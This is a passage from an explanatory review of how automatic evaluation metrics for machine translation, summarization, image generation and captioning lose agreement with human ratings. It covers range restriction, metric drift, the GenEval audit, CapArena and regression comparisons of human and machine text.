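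They then kept the group size fixed at four. They sorted the systems by human score and computed the correlation over the worst four, then moved up one system at a time until they reached the best four. For German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth. On the systems ranked first to fourth, a group that differs by only one system, both correlations dropped to –1. Across language pairs, they found no consistent trend from weak groups to strong ones, and groups of eight gave steadier results.

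Chance can turn a positive correlation into a negative one, which range restriction can't do by itself. If the true correlation is 0.53 and scores follow a normal distribution, a sample of four systems will show a negative correlation about 18% of the time. With 15 systems, this happens less than 2% of the time.

Mathur and colleagues were more worried about outliers, so they removed systems whose human scores were very far from the median and recomputed the correlations. YiSi-2 in the table is the version of YiSi-1 that compares a translation with the source instead of a reference.

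| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | –0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In the English–German contest, two of the 22 systems were outliers. YiSi-2's correlation was high because it gave a very low score to one of them, which was terrible, but it had no detectable ability to order the other 20. BLEU's correlation for Gujarati–English rose when the outlier was removed, because BLEU had scored that system too high. A metric can therefore seem to get worse from one contest to the next just because the later one has no very bad entry.

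BLEU's agreement with human scores did not simply decline over the years. On English–German, it was low for most of 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues tentatively attribute this to strong rule-based systems that BLEU underrated. Most metrics correlated well with human scores once neural systems had taken over.

Part of the 2019 result still holds, namely that metrics often put small groups of similar systems in the wrong order, whether those systems are good or poor. The stronger claim, that metrics fail because systems have become good, no longer has support. Mathur and colleagues considered the data, typically 10 to 15 systems per language pair, insufficient to confirm or refute it.

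### The dispute over high-scoring summaries

Researchers had a similar argument about summarization. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) argued that the human ratings used to validate metrics came from contests in 2008 and 2009, and that later systems scored higher than almost anything in those contests. Nobody had rated summaries this good, so he measured whether the metrics agreed with one another.

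To obtain high-scoring summaries, he used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines sentences from the source articles and keeps the combinations that a given metric scores highest. He ran it for five metrics and kept every summary that beat LexRank, a common baseline system, on at least one of them. He measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of summary pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The τ between ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the summaries from the old contests and –0.19 on the high-scoring ones. Even between ROUGE-2 and another metric that uses two-word runs, τ fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

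If two metrics rank the same summaries in opposite orders, at least one of them must disagree with people. But Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, showed that this disagreement is not limited to high-scoring summaries. They divided the summaries into three bands of equal width by average score. The rank correlation τ between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 over all the summaries from the 2008 and 2009 data, but only 0.24 in the lowest band, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. On CNN/DailyMail, a newer collection of news articles, it was 0.70 overall and between 0.32 and 0.41 within the bands. They concluded that agreement depended on how wide the range of scores was, and that how high the scores were had little effect.

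Peyrard had anticipated this objection. His high-scoring group covered 38% of the possible range and the old contest summaries covered 35%, but the metrics agreed only on the old summaries. Bhandari and colleagues' bands don't explain that difference.

The way Peyrard selected summaries might explain the decline. A summary that did badly on one metric could enter the high-scoring group only by doing well on another, which lowers the correlation between metrics within that group. Sackett and colleagues simulated a similar problem with test scores. When they kept only the people in the top half on the sum of two tests, the correlation between the tests fell from 0.50 to 0.05. When the tests were initially unrelated, the same selection produced a correlation of –0.47. Peyrard's rule did not use a sum, but it also pushes the correlation down. The bands that Bhandari and colleagues used have the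 same problem, since they sorted summaries by the average of the metrics' scores.

So both experiments probably exaggerate how much the metrics disagree within a narrow range, and neither measured agreement with people on the new summaries. Both papers call for new human ratings. Grouping summaries by those ratings instead of by metric scores would prevent this kind of selection from distorting the result.

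### The same systems on two works by Galen

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) separates the spread of translation quality from the age of the systems unusually well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated 20 ancient Greek passages, ten from each of two works by the second-century Greek physician Galen. Experts rated all 60 translations out of 100 using a version of MQM, without knowing which model had produced them.

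One work is an explanation of Galen's theory of bodily mixtures. All three models translated it well, with an average of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8. The other is a collection of drug recipes, with an average of 79.9 and a standard deviation of 26.2. The models translated most of its passages nearly as well as the first work, but all three badly mistranslated two passages full of rare names for plants and minerals. The last column applies the range-restriction formula to the results for the recipes, with $u$ = 4.8/26.2, or 0.18.

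| Correlation with experts | Both works | Drug recipes | Theory | Theory, predicted by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.85 | –0.10 | 0.28 |
| COMET | 0.60 | 0.62 | –0.07 | 0.14 |
| chrF++ | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.45 | 0.42 | –0.08 | 0.08 |

The overall correlations came mainly from the recipes, and no metric could distinguish among the good translations. The observed figures for the theory text are a little lower than the formula predicts, but with 30 translations of only ten passages, chance could explain much of the difference. The two works also differ in their reference translations as well as their spread, since the theory text had two published references and the recipes had one that the team wrote.

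BERTScore's correlation was 0.85 on one work and about zero on the other. Newer systems can't explain the difference, because the systems and metrics were the same for both works. Someone who had tested the metric on the recipes one year and on the theory the next might have wrongly reported a large drift over time.

A high correlation also hid some serious errors. The experts gave ChatGPT's translation of one recipe passage a score of zero, but COMET gave it 73.3, just below its average of 75.1 for ChatGPT's recipe translations. BLEU made the opposite error on another passage, giving 9.1 to a translation that the experts rated 95.7.

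### Telling drift from narrowing

Drift changes the score a metric gives to a given level of quality, whereas narrowing only brings systems closer together in quality. Suppose a metric gives an average of 35 points to older systems that people rate at 80, but 31 to this year's systems with the same rating. The metric now has a signed error of four points against the new systems, which narrowing can't produce because the systems being compared are equal in quality. If the error was two points last year, the metric is drifting.

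Researchers can test whether a metric has drifted by fitting a line to the metric scores and human ratings of older systems, then measuring how far each newer system is above or below it. If the systems have only become closer in quality, the new ones should scatter evenly around the old line. If the metric has drifted in one direction, they should fall mostly on one side of the line, and further from it with each generation. New human ratings showed a growing error of this kind in GenEval, a test for image generators.

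However, a curved relation between metric scores and human ratings can look like drift. If a metric's scores level off near the top, it underrates all excellent systems, old or new, but a straight line fitted to weaker systems will make this look like a bias against new ones. Comparing old and new systems of equal quality avoids the problem, but there may be no old systems as good as the best new ones. The human ratings must also use the same scale throughout, or a change in how strictly people rate will look like a change in the metric.

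A metric's errors on new systems can also grow in both directions, without consistently favoring or penalizing those systems. Its correlation then falls further than the formula predicts from the narrower spread alone. Checking for this extra drop is a weaker test, because correlations over a dozen systems vary so much by chance.

A signed error that all the new systems share matters mainly on a leaderboard that lists them beside older ones.

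### Why narrowing still harms a leaderboard

If range restriction explains a fall in correlation, the metric is as accurate as before, but that may no longer be enough to rank the best systems correctly. The next table shows how a metric's correlation falls from 0.9 as the spread of quality shrinks. The last column gives the chance that the metric ranks two randomly chosen systems in the same order as people do, assuming normally distributed scores.

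| Spread of quality, relative to the original | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

If the spread among systems falls by 70%, a metric's scatter must also fall by 70% to keep its correlation at 0.9. If the scatter stays the same, the correlation falls as the systems converge.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings when systems differ by no more than the gains researchers typically report. In the recent summarization papers it surveyed, the average reported gain was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The paper used two collections of human ratings, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25. Over all pairs of systems, Kendall's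 τ between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were at most 0.5 points apart, it fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 and the human ratings agreed on the better system in 54% of pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues computed the metric scores on all 11,490 test articles instead of the usual 100 or so that people had rated, so small samples of text don't explain the result. But SummEval has only about 24 close pairs of systems, and the human ratings may not be precise enough to order them either. Deutsch and colleagues call the figures their best estimates and say that definitive conclusions may not be possible.

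Translation has the same difficulty. Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest and found that when BLEU rose by one or two points, a typical gain in published papers, human raters saw a real improvement only about half the time. When BLEU showed no significant difference, people still preferred one of the systems in half the cases. chrF and YiSi-1 made fewer mistakes than BLEU. Reporting several metrics together only partly guards against these errors, because more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were made by all five metrics in the comparison.

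Some newer metrics also give good systems very similar scores. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), average human scores for nine systems ranged from 78.6 to 90.9 out of 100, about 12% of the scale. A large version of CometKiwi spread the same systems over 5.6% of its scale, and a reference-free version of MetricX spread them over 3.4%. A narrow range is a problem when the gaps between systems are no larger than the metric's errors, but is otherwise harmless because the scores can be rescaled.

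Deutsch and colleagues argue that even if many reported gains are illusory, a field that keeps selecting for higher scores should still improve on average, because large differences in ROUGE do reflect differences in quality. This argument works if the metric's errors are random and cancel out over many small steps. Errors that consistently favour one kind of system would instead add up, and researchers could follow the metric in the wrong direction for years.

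*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends constantly collecting human ratings of current, closely matched systems. Comparing such systems takes many ratings, but a metric can reduce the number needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) score a large set of texts with the metric and correct its error using a smaller set that people have also rated (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*). Suppose system A scores two points higher than system B on the metric across the large set. On the rated texts, A also scores two points higher on the metric, but people rate it one point lower. The correction is minus three points, so the combined estimate puts A one point behind B. The full method also gives the metric less weight when it tracks human ratings poorly.

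The estimate that combines human ratings with metric scores is unbiased even if the metric is biased, so it guards against drift as well as noise. It reduces the number of human ratings needed by roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's and the raters' score differences on single texts, so a correlation of 0.6 means about 36% fewer ratings. Two systems can differ widely on individual texts and still have nearly equal averages, so a metric can remain useful here after it can no longer rank the systems on its own.

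## New human ratings of old benchmarks

Another way to look for metric drift is to audit an old leaderboard. Auditors run newer generators on the original test set, score the outputs with the original metric, and pay people to judge the same outputs. They then subtract each generator's metric score from its human score, which gives a signed gap that range restriction can't produce.

The difference between a metric's score and the human score only makes sense if both use the same unit. GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, meets this condition because both scores are the percentage of images that match their prompts.

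### How GenEval scores an image

In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) built 553 short prompts from templates such as "a photo of a [color] [object]". The prompts cover six tasks: a single object, two objects, counting (from two to four), colour, relative position, and two objects with different colours.

To score an image, the program first uses the object detector Mask2Former to find the objects named in the prompt. It accepts detections with a confidence above 0.3, or 0.9 in the counting task, where the lower threshold produced too many false copies. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart. For colour, it crops the image to the object's box, turns the background grey and passes the crop to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP then selects the best fit among phrases that differ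 only in the colour word. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

GenEval detects objects with Mask2Former, a model trained on the labelled real-world photographs in COCO. To test whether this also worked on generated images, Ghosh and colleagues gathered 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. The images came in equal parts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, another generator called IF-XL, and a search of a large web collection. GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. Known failures included objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and simple artistic styles such as clip art.

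### The GenEval audit of December 2025

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the human check with eight generators from 2022 to 2025. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. A separate question about image quality helped raters avoid marking down correct but ugly images. All three raters agreed on 85.1% of the images.

Six of the generators were also trained to work with rewritten prompts, in which a language model expands a short request into a detailed description. Each of these six made a second set of images from rewritten prompts, though GenEval and the raters still judged the images against the original prompts. That makes 14 sets of 553 images, with three annotations per image, or 23,226 annotations.

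| | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten | GenEval, rewritten | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | –2.4 | | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
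| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers that use GenEval usually report gains of two or three points over the previous best system, so the Gemini error is several times larger than the differences researchers want to measure.

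The errors also changed the ranking. Without rewriting, GenEval put 25 of the 28 pairs of generators in the same order as people did, but it ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. With rewriting, only eight of the 15 pairs matched the human order. Some of those mistakes hardly matter, because the human scores of the four best generators were within two points of each other, and a gap that small could be chance with 553 images. Others were serious, such as scoring Stable Diffusion 3.5 slightly above Gemini when people scored it almost four points below.

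The four newest-generation systems in the audit (Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini) all reached at least 94.8% with rewritten prompts, so the test is saturated. Flux came out in August 2024, more than a year before the audit. During that time GenEval's own scores stayed below 90, which made it look as if systems had plenty of room to improve.

### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the images. In one example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush, but the detector labelled it a bird. They suggest that the background misled the detector, since COCO's photographs usually show toothbrushes in a bathroom or someone's hand, and the sky is a more typical setting for birds. *DynEval* (2026) likewise reports that detector-based scoring often fails on artistic styles that are rare or absent in the detector's training data.

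But the gap would also have grown if the detector had stayed exactly as accurate as it was in 2023. Suppose it misjudges 17% of all images, the rate of disagreement with annotators when GenEval came out. If a share $H$ of the images is correct, the reported score $R$ is

$$R = 0.83H + 0.17(1-H)$$

Mistakes in the two directions cancel out when about half the images are correct, but when 93% are correct, nearly every mistake is a correct image marked wrong. The formula gives 45.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which actually scored 44.8, and 78.4 for Gemini, which scored 75.4. Without rewriting, the formula's result is within four points of the actual score for all eight generators, and it is too low for Bagel and Qwen-Image.

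The 17% may be too high, since it includes disagreements caused by the annotators' own mistakes. With the 9% error rate on unanimous images, the formula gives Gemini 85.3, ten points above its actual score, which would mean the detector had become much less accurate. We can't tell from net gaps which is right. That would require agreement rates on single images, for old and new generators, with the same raters.

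The other test for drift, which compares generators of equal quality, also gives mixed results. With rewritten prompts, Flux scored 95.3 and Qwen-Image 94.8 in human ratings, but they scored 79.6 and 87.2 on GenEval. GenEval therefore underrates some generators more than others, but its error doesn't simply grow with each release, since Flux is the older of the two.

A leaderboard's metric can become misleading even if it stays just as accurate on single images, because a constant error rate causes a growing bias once most outputs are correct.

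### Judges also age

Many newer image benchmarks have replaced object detectors with model judges that answer questions about an image. VQAScore, one of the most popular methods, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether such judges also become outdated. They ran VQAScore with three models from the same family: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). All three scored the same images from the eight generators, and people had already marked which images were correct. They measured agreement with the human labels by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 50%.

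Each judge agreed well with people on generators released before it, but less well on those released later. This is better evidence of ageing than the growing GenEval gap, because AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of correct images. The newest judge also did well on the recent generators, so their images weren't impossible to judge.

Still, Qwen3-VL is more capable than the older judge, as well as newer. Good generators tend to make subtler mistakes, which a weaker judge may miss however old it is. The figures for the oldest generators also rest on very few correct images. Only 10 of the 400 rated images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 without rewriting were fully correct, and 17 of those from Stable Diffusion XL.

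### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues propose a replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 harder prompts. Each contains three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. People judged every atom separately, and an image counted as correct only if all its atoms were right. Qwen-Image with rewriting did best, with 85.3% of atoms correct but only 35.8% of images.

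The new metric, Soft-TIFA, asks Qwen3-VL one question per atom and records the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to the right answer. It then averages the probabilities for the image's $K$ atoms in one of two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)^{1/K}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of correct atoms. The geometric mean (GM) falls sharply when any atom is wrong, so it is closer to the all-or-nothing human verdict. If four atoms each have a probability of 0.98 and the fifth has 0.05, the AM is 0.79 and the GM is 0.54.

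Soft-TIFA with GM reached an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, an older method in which a language model writes the questions. It also declined less than VQAScore on generators newer than the judge. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a question about one object may be easier to answer on an unfamiliar kind of image than a question about the whole scene. But with GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore did slightly better, at 91.2% against 90.6% for Soft-TIFA with GM.

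A high AUROC doesn't make the scores accurate. In the example above, a person would give the image zero, not 0.54. Without rewriting, Gemini averaged 44.6 under GM, while people found 31.0% of its images correct. This 13.6-point gap was there from the start and is almost as large as GenEval's, but in the opposite direction. The ranking was better, with 26 of 28 pairs in the same order as in the human ratings, but Soft-TIFA scores are not percentages of correct images. The judge was also much too strict on verbs such as "chasing", where the four strongest generators averaged 31.4 from the judge and 65.0 from people.

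Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift if images change enough, and call for continual audits. Scores have already risen quickly. In May 2026, *EPIC*, by Mun, Cho and Ok, raised a generator's GM score from 34.2 to 71.5 by checking each image against the prompt and then editing it or starting again. By October, a system in *Look Back to Move Forward* had reached 84.3. Both scores come from Soft-TIFA, and the original human ratings cover only the eight older generators.

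Generators have improved a lot since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 of them on a ten-point scale. Qwen-Image, one of the two best in the GenEval audit without rewriting, scored 2.7, and GPT Image 2 scored 9.1.

Some researchers now use a second judge as a safeguard. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from Qwen3-VL and from InternVL3.5, a model from another family that answers the same questions. A second judge helps more when the two make different mistakes. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for the strongest image models, the automatic verdict matched the human majority on 95.3% of 365 questions. Three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree with each other about 91% of the time. The actual figure was above 96%, so the judges probably share many of their mistakes.

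The same study also found that a judge needs more than the image for some questions. On 117 questions that required supporting evidence, a judge agreed with people only 68.4% of the time without the evidence, compared with 91.5% with it.

### From images to text: the GPT-3 summaries

These results apply only partly to text. GenEval's detector was trained on old images and then had to recognise new kinds, and COMET, which was trained on old translations, is in a similar position. BLEU and ROUGE are not trained on data, so they can't become outdated in this way, but they can still fail when generators stop writing like the references.

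Text audits also need a different measure of error. A ROUGE score of 30 has no equivalent on a human rating scale, so auditors cannot calculate the error by subtracting one score from the other. Instead, they look for reversals, where the system with the clearly higher metric score is the one people like less.

The best-known case is *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), which compared three systems. GPT-3 wrote its summaries from a one-line instruction. BRIO, then the leading specialist system, had been trained on thousands of news articles paired with reference summaries. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including standard summarization datasets. The systems summarized 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles, all recent enough that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen them. For each article, three crowdworkers chose the best and worst summaries,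 and they could choose more than one.

| | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

ROUGE-L reversed this result. On 500 older CNN articles with references, it gave BRIO 31.4 and GPT-3 24.7. On the BBC collection, XSum, the scores were 41.0 and 20.6, a difference of 20 points in the wrong direction. At the time, researchers knew that small differences in ROUGE were unreliable but generally trusted differences of five points or more. Deutsch and colleagues also assumed that large differences reflected quality when they argued that the field should still improve on average.

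The references explain much of the reversal. In the CNN collection, they are the bullet points published with each article on the website. In XSum, they are the article's first sentence, which is removed from the text the system has to summarize. BRIO, unlike GPT-3, had learned to imitate these texts, so its style raised its ROUGE scores. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE in every collection except the one it hadn't trained on, where it lost.

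Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), concluded that low-quality reference summaries had limited earlier studies and made people look worse at summarizing than they are. They paid freelance writers for new summaries, and raters judged the best language models' summaries to be about as good as the writers'.

Goyal and colleagues also tried seven reference-free metrics, and none matched the human ranking on both collections, so better references would not have fixed everything. Several metrics that check whether a summary is factually faithful gave GPT-3 low scores, although the researchers rarely found factual errors in its summaries. Some of these metrics were trained on the same references, and developers had validated the others only on older systems.

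The study doesn't establish how strong the preference was on any one article. Raters unanimously chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of the articles. The human ratings and the metric scores also came from different articles. On the BBC articles, poor training data often caused BRIO to produce broken summaries, which the researchers replaced by hand where they could. On CNN, where BRIO didn't have this problem, people still preferred GPT-3 by 22 percentage points.

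### Captions that outgrew their metrics

Image captioning has changed in a similar way. Captions in COCO, the older standard, average about ten words, while current vision-language models write whole paragraphs. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 human judgments between October 2024 and February 2025. For each judgment, an annotator saw two detailed captions of the same photograph and chose the better one. The captions came from 14 models and from people.

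They then used each metric to score the same contests. Caption-level agreement is the share of contests in which the metric's result matched the annotators', including ties. Model-level agreement is the rank correlation between the metric's leaderboard and the annotators' leaderboard.

| | Caption level | Model level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| VDC-Score, which turns the reference into questions | 0.557 | 0.890 |
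| METEOR, which matches words and synonyms | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| CIDEr, which matches word sequences | 0.384 | –0.279 |
| CLIPScore, which compares image and text vectors | 0.325 | –0.574 |

A leaderboard based on CLIPScore would have been negatively correlated with the human ranking. Text length may be one cause, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text. But a version of CLIPScore for longer texts also had a negative correlation, –0.226, so truncation isn't the whole explanation. Choosing the longer caption did better than BLEU, CIDEr and CLIPScore at both levels.

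METEOR shows why a metric's accuracy on single captions can differ from its accuracy on models' win rates. It was only about five percentage points behind GPT-4o on single captions, but its errors consistently favoured some models and penalized others. On average, its estimate of a model's win rate was off by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o, whose errors were closer to random and largely cancelled out over thousands of contests.

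CapArena is only partly an audit, because the task changed along with the generators. CLIPScore had agreed with human judgments on short captions, but nobody had shown that it worked on long ones. The result therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of longer captions. Either explanation is a reason to doubt rankings of captioning models that still rely on CIDEr or CLIPScore.

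GPT-4o's lead also needs some caution, since it was both the judge and one of the models being judged. On the most closely matched models, it agreed with annotators 55.7% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 62.0% of the time. *VELA* (2025) introduced another benchmark, LongCap-Arena, so researchers can test metrics on a second collection of human judgments. It covers captions from ten models, and the captions average over 100 words.

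Some researchers still report old metrics they distrust. *RubiCap* (2026) reports BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L for its captions "for completeness", but notes that these metrics correlate weakly with human judgment on open-ended captioning.

### Similarity scores for chatbot answers

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent rating study of text. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 volunteers each asked ten chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, 62 questions. They then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each answer preserved the content of an expert's reference answer, without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 29,140 ratings.

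Automatic measures of similarity to the references explained 1.8% of the variance in the human judgments. The correlation was slightly negative, meaning that answers more similar to the reference tended to get worse ratings. People put Claude 33.5 percentage points ahead of ChatGPT, while the similarity metrics put it only 1.2 points ahead. Range restriction is unlikely to explain the weak correlation, because the human ratings differed so much between models.

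Despite its title, the study does not measure metric drift. It uses "response drift" to mean the distance between an answer and the reference, which the researchers measured only once. There are no earlier ratings to show that the same metrics used to work better.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Eight of the ten models averaged between 1.8 and 1.9, between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful". Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer can get a low rating if it takes a different approach from the reference. Since the raters were judging closeness to the reference, similarity metrics should have done well. They failed almost completely, so either the metrics miss what people consider faithful or the ratings reflect something other than faithfulness to the text. The study's statistical checks don't rule out the second possibility.

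### Few generators, new raters and competing metrics

An audit may collect thousands of ratings but compare only a handful of generators. Only two of the eight generators in the GenEval audit came out before GenEval, so any claim about how GenEval used to perform rests mainly on those two and on the original validation. Scores also depend on the set-up. Ghosh and colleagues reported a GenEval score of 50% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the audit reported 44.8%. That difference is larger than the gap between GenEval's scores and human ratings for either of the two oldest generators.

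Each study also recruited its own raters. Ghosh and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked for object counts, colours and positions, while Kamath and colleagues hired a contractor and asked a yes-or-no question. The later audit had old and new generators rated together, so the raters don't change within its table, but its results can't be compared exactly with the 2023 validation. For GenEval 2, most images had only one rater, after a pilot in which three raters all agreed on 91% of 200 cases. CapArena's annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors.

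Many auditors also propose a replacement. Kamath and colleagues released GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA, and Cheng and colleagues released an automatic version of CapArena with GPT-4o as the judge. This gives researchers a reason to choose a test on which the old metric does badly and the new one does well, though it doesn't invalidate the human ratings. Soft-TIFA, for example, uses the templates that generated the GenEval 2 prompts, so its lead on that benchmark may not extend to ordinary requests.

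*Imagen 3* (2024) had a different purpose, which was to promote Google's own generator, but it also used 366,569 human ratings of six generators to test whether common metrics could still separate strong ones. CLIP got the order wrong in most cases. A version of VQAScore that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people 80% of the time, and Gecko, another question-based metric, did so 73.3% of the time. When the two metrics agreed, they matched people 94.4% of the time.

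The Imagen team also computed FID, an older measure of how closely generated images resemble a set of real ones, where lower is better. Stable Diffusion XL scored 13.2 and Imagen 3 scored 17.2, although people preferred Imagen 3. The team attributes Imagen 3's higher FID to deliberately making its colours more vivid than those in the COCO photographs.

GenEval's problems are not a reason to give up on detectors in general. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests prompts that say what an image should leave out, and its new detector-based metric agreed with people at least as well as the best of eight model judges. Here, too, the researchers were evaluating a metric they had proposed themselves.

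*DefaultShift* (2026) tested whether an automatic evaluator was less accurate on images from two faster variants of a standard generator, and found no statistically significant drop. Three people labelled each of the 300 images. The evaluator identified colours correctly in 93.3% of the standard generator's images and in 89.5% and 90.7% of the variants' images. With so few images, the difference between 93.3% and 89.5% is compatible with anything from a gain of 4.6 percentage points to a loss of 12.

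## Regression comparisons of human and machine text

Most of the audits compared machines with one another. Comparing machines with human writers can reveal a bias that favours every machine on a leaderboard. Kasai and colleagues made this comparison with a regression that used expert ratings of news summaries, photo captions and translations from the 2020 WMT contest.

### The mixed-effects model

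Average scores alone would settle little, because a metric that scores human translations lower might be right. The regression therefore compares human and machine texts that people rated equally. It models the score $s_{i,j,k}$ that metric $j$ gives to the text from generator $i$ for test item $k$ as

$$s_{i,j,k} = \beta_0^j\, m_i + \beta_1^j\, h_{i,k} + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{i,j,k}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if a machine wrote the text and 0 if a person did, and $h_{i,k}$ is the human rating. The random effect $\gamma_k$ adjusts for each test item, since some sentences get low scores no matter who translates them. The last term is random error.

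The coefficient $\beta_0$ measures how much higher the metric scores a machine's text than a person's when both have the same human rating and respond to the same item. A positive value means the metric overrates machine text relative to human text. Kasai and colleagues standardized every metric's scores, so $\beta_0$ is measured in standard deviations of the metric's score.

BLEU's coefficient for Chinese–English was 0.62. When expert raters give the same score to a professional translation and a machine translation of the same sentence, the machine translation's BLEU score is, on average, 0.62 standard deviations higher. If BLEU scores followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would move a translation from the median to the 73rd percentile.

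A reference-based metric can score a human translation only if a second human translation serves as the reference. The Chinese–English data had translations from two professional services, so Kasai and colleagues scored each against the other.

| $\beta_0$ | Chinese–English | Chinese–English, swapped | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| COMET | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
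| COMET-QE, reference-free | 0.13 | 0.03 | –0.17 |
| Prism-src, reference-free | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.46 |

The 90% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 either way, but the swap halved BLEU's coefficient. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the sentences but not differences between translators. With only two human translations to score, the direction of BLEU's bias is much better established than its size.

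For captions, CIDEr's coefficient was 0.43, while CLIPScore's was –0.04, too close to zero to show a bias either way. But a coefficient of zero doesn't make a metric good, since random scores would also produce one. CLIPScore later failed on long captions.

The news results are the hardest to interpret. ROUGE-L had a coefficient of 0.33 and COMET –0.17, but the "human" summaries were the bullet points published with each article, joined together automatically. Some contained web addresses or were incoherent. Kasai and colleagues suspect that this noise explains the neutral and negative coefficients, so these figures are weak evidence of how metrics score a summary that someone set out to write.

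### Why varied writing scores lower

Kasai and colleagues' explanation is that human writing is more varied than machine text. A good human translation is therefore likely to differ from any single reference, which lowers its score on a reference-based metric.

Suppose half of all translators translate a phrase one way, 30% a second way and 20% a third, and all three are equally good. A machine that always picks the most common wording matches a randomly chosen reference 50% of the time. Another randomly chosen translator matches that reference 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The machine scores higher than the translator, although its wording is no better.

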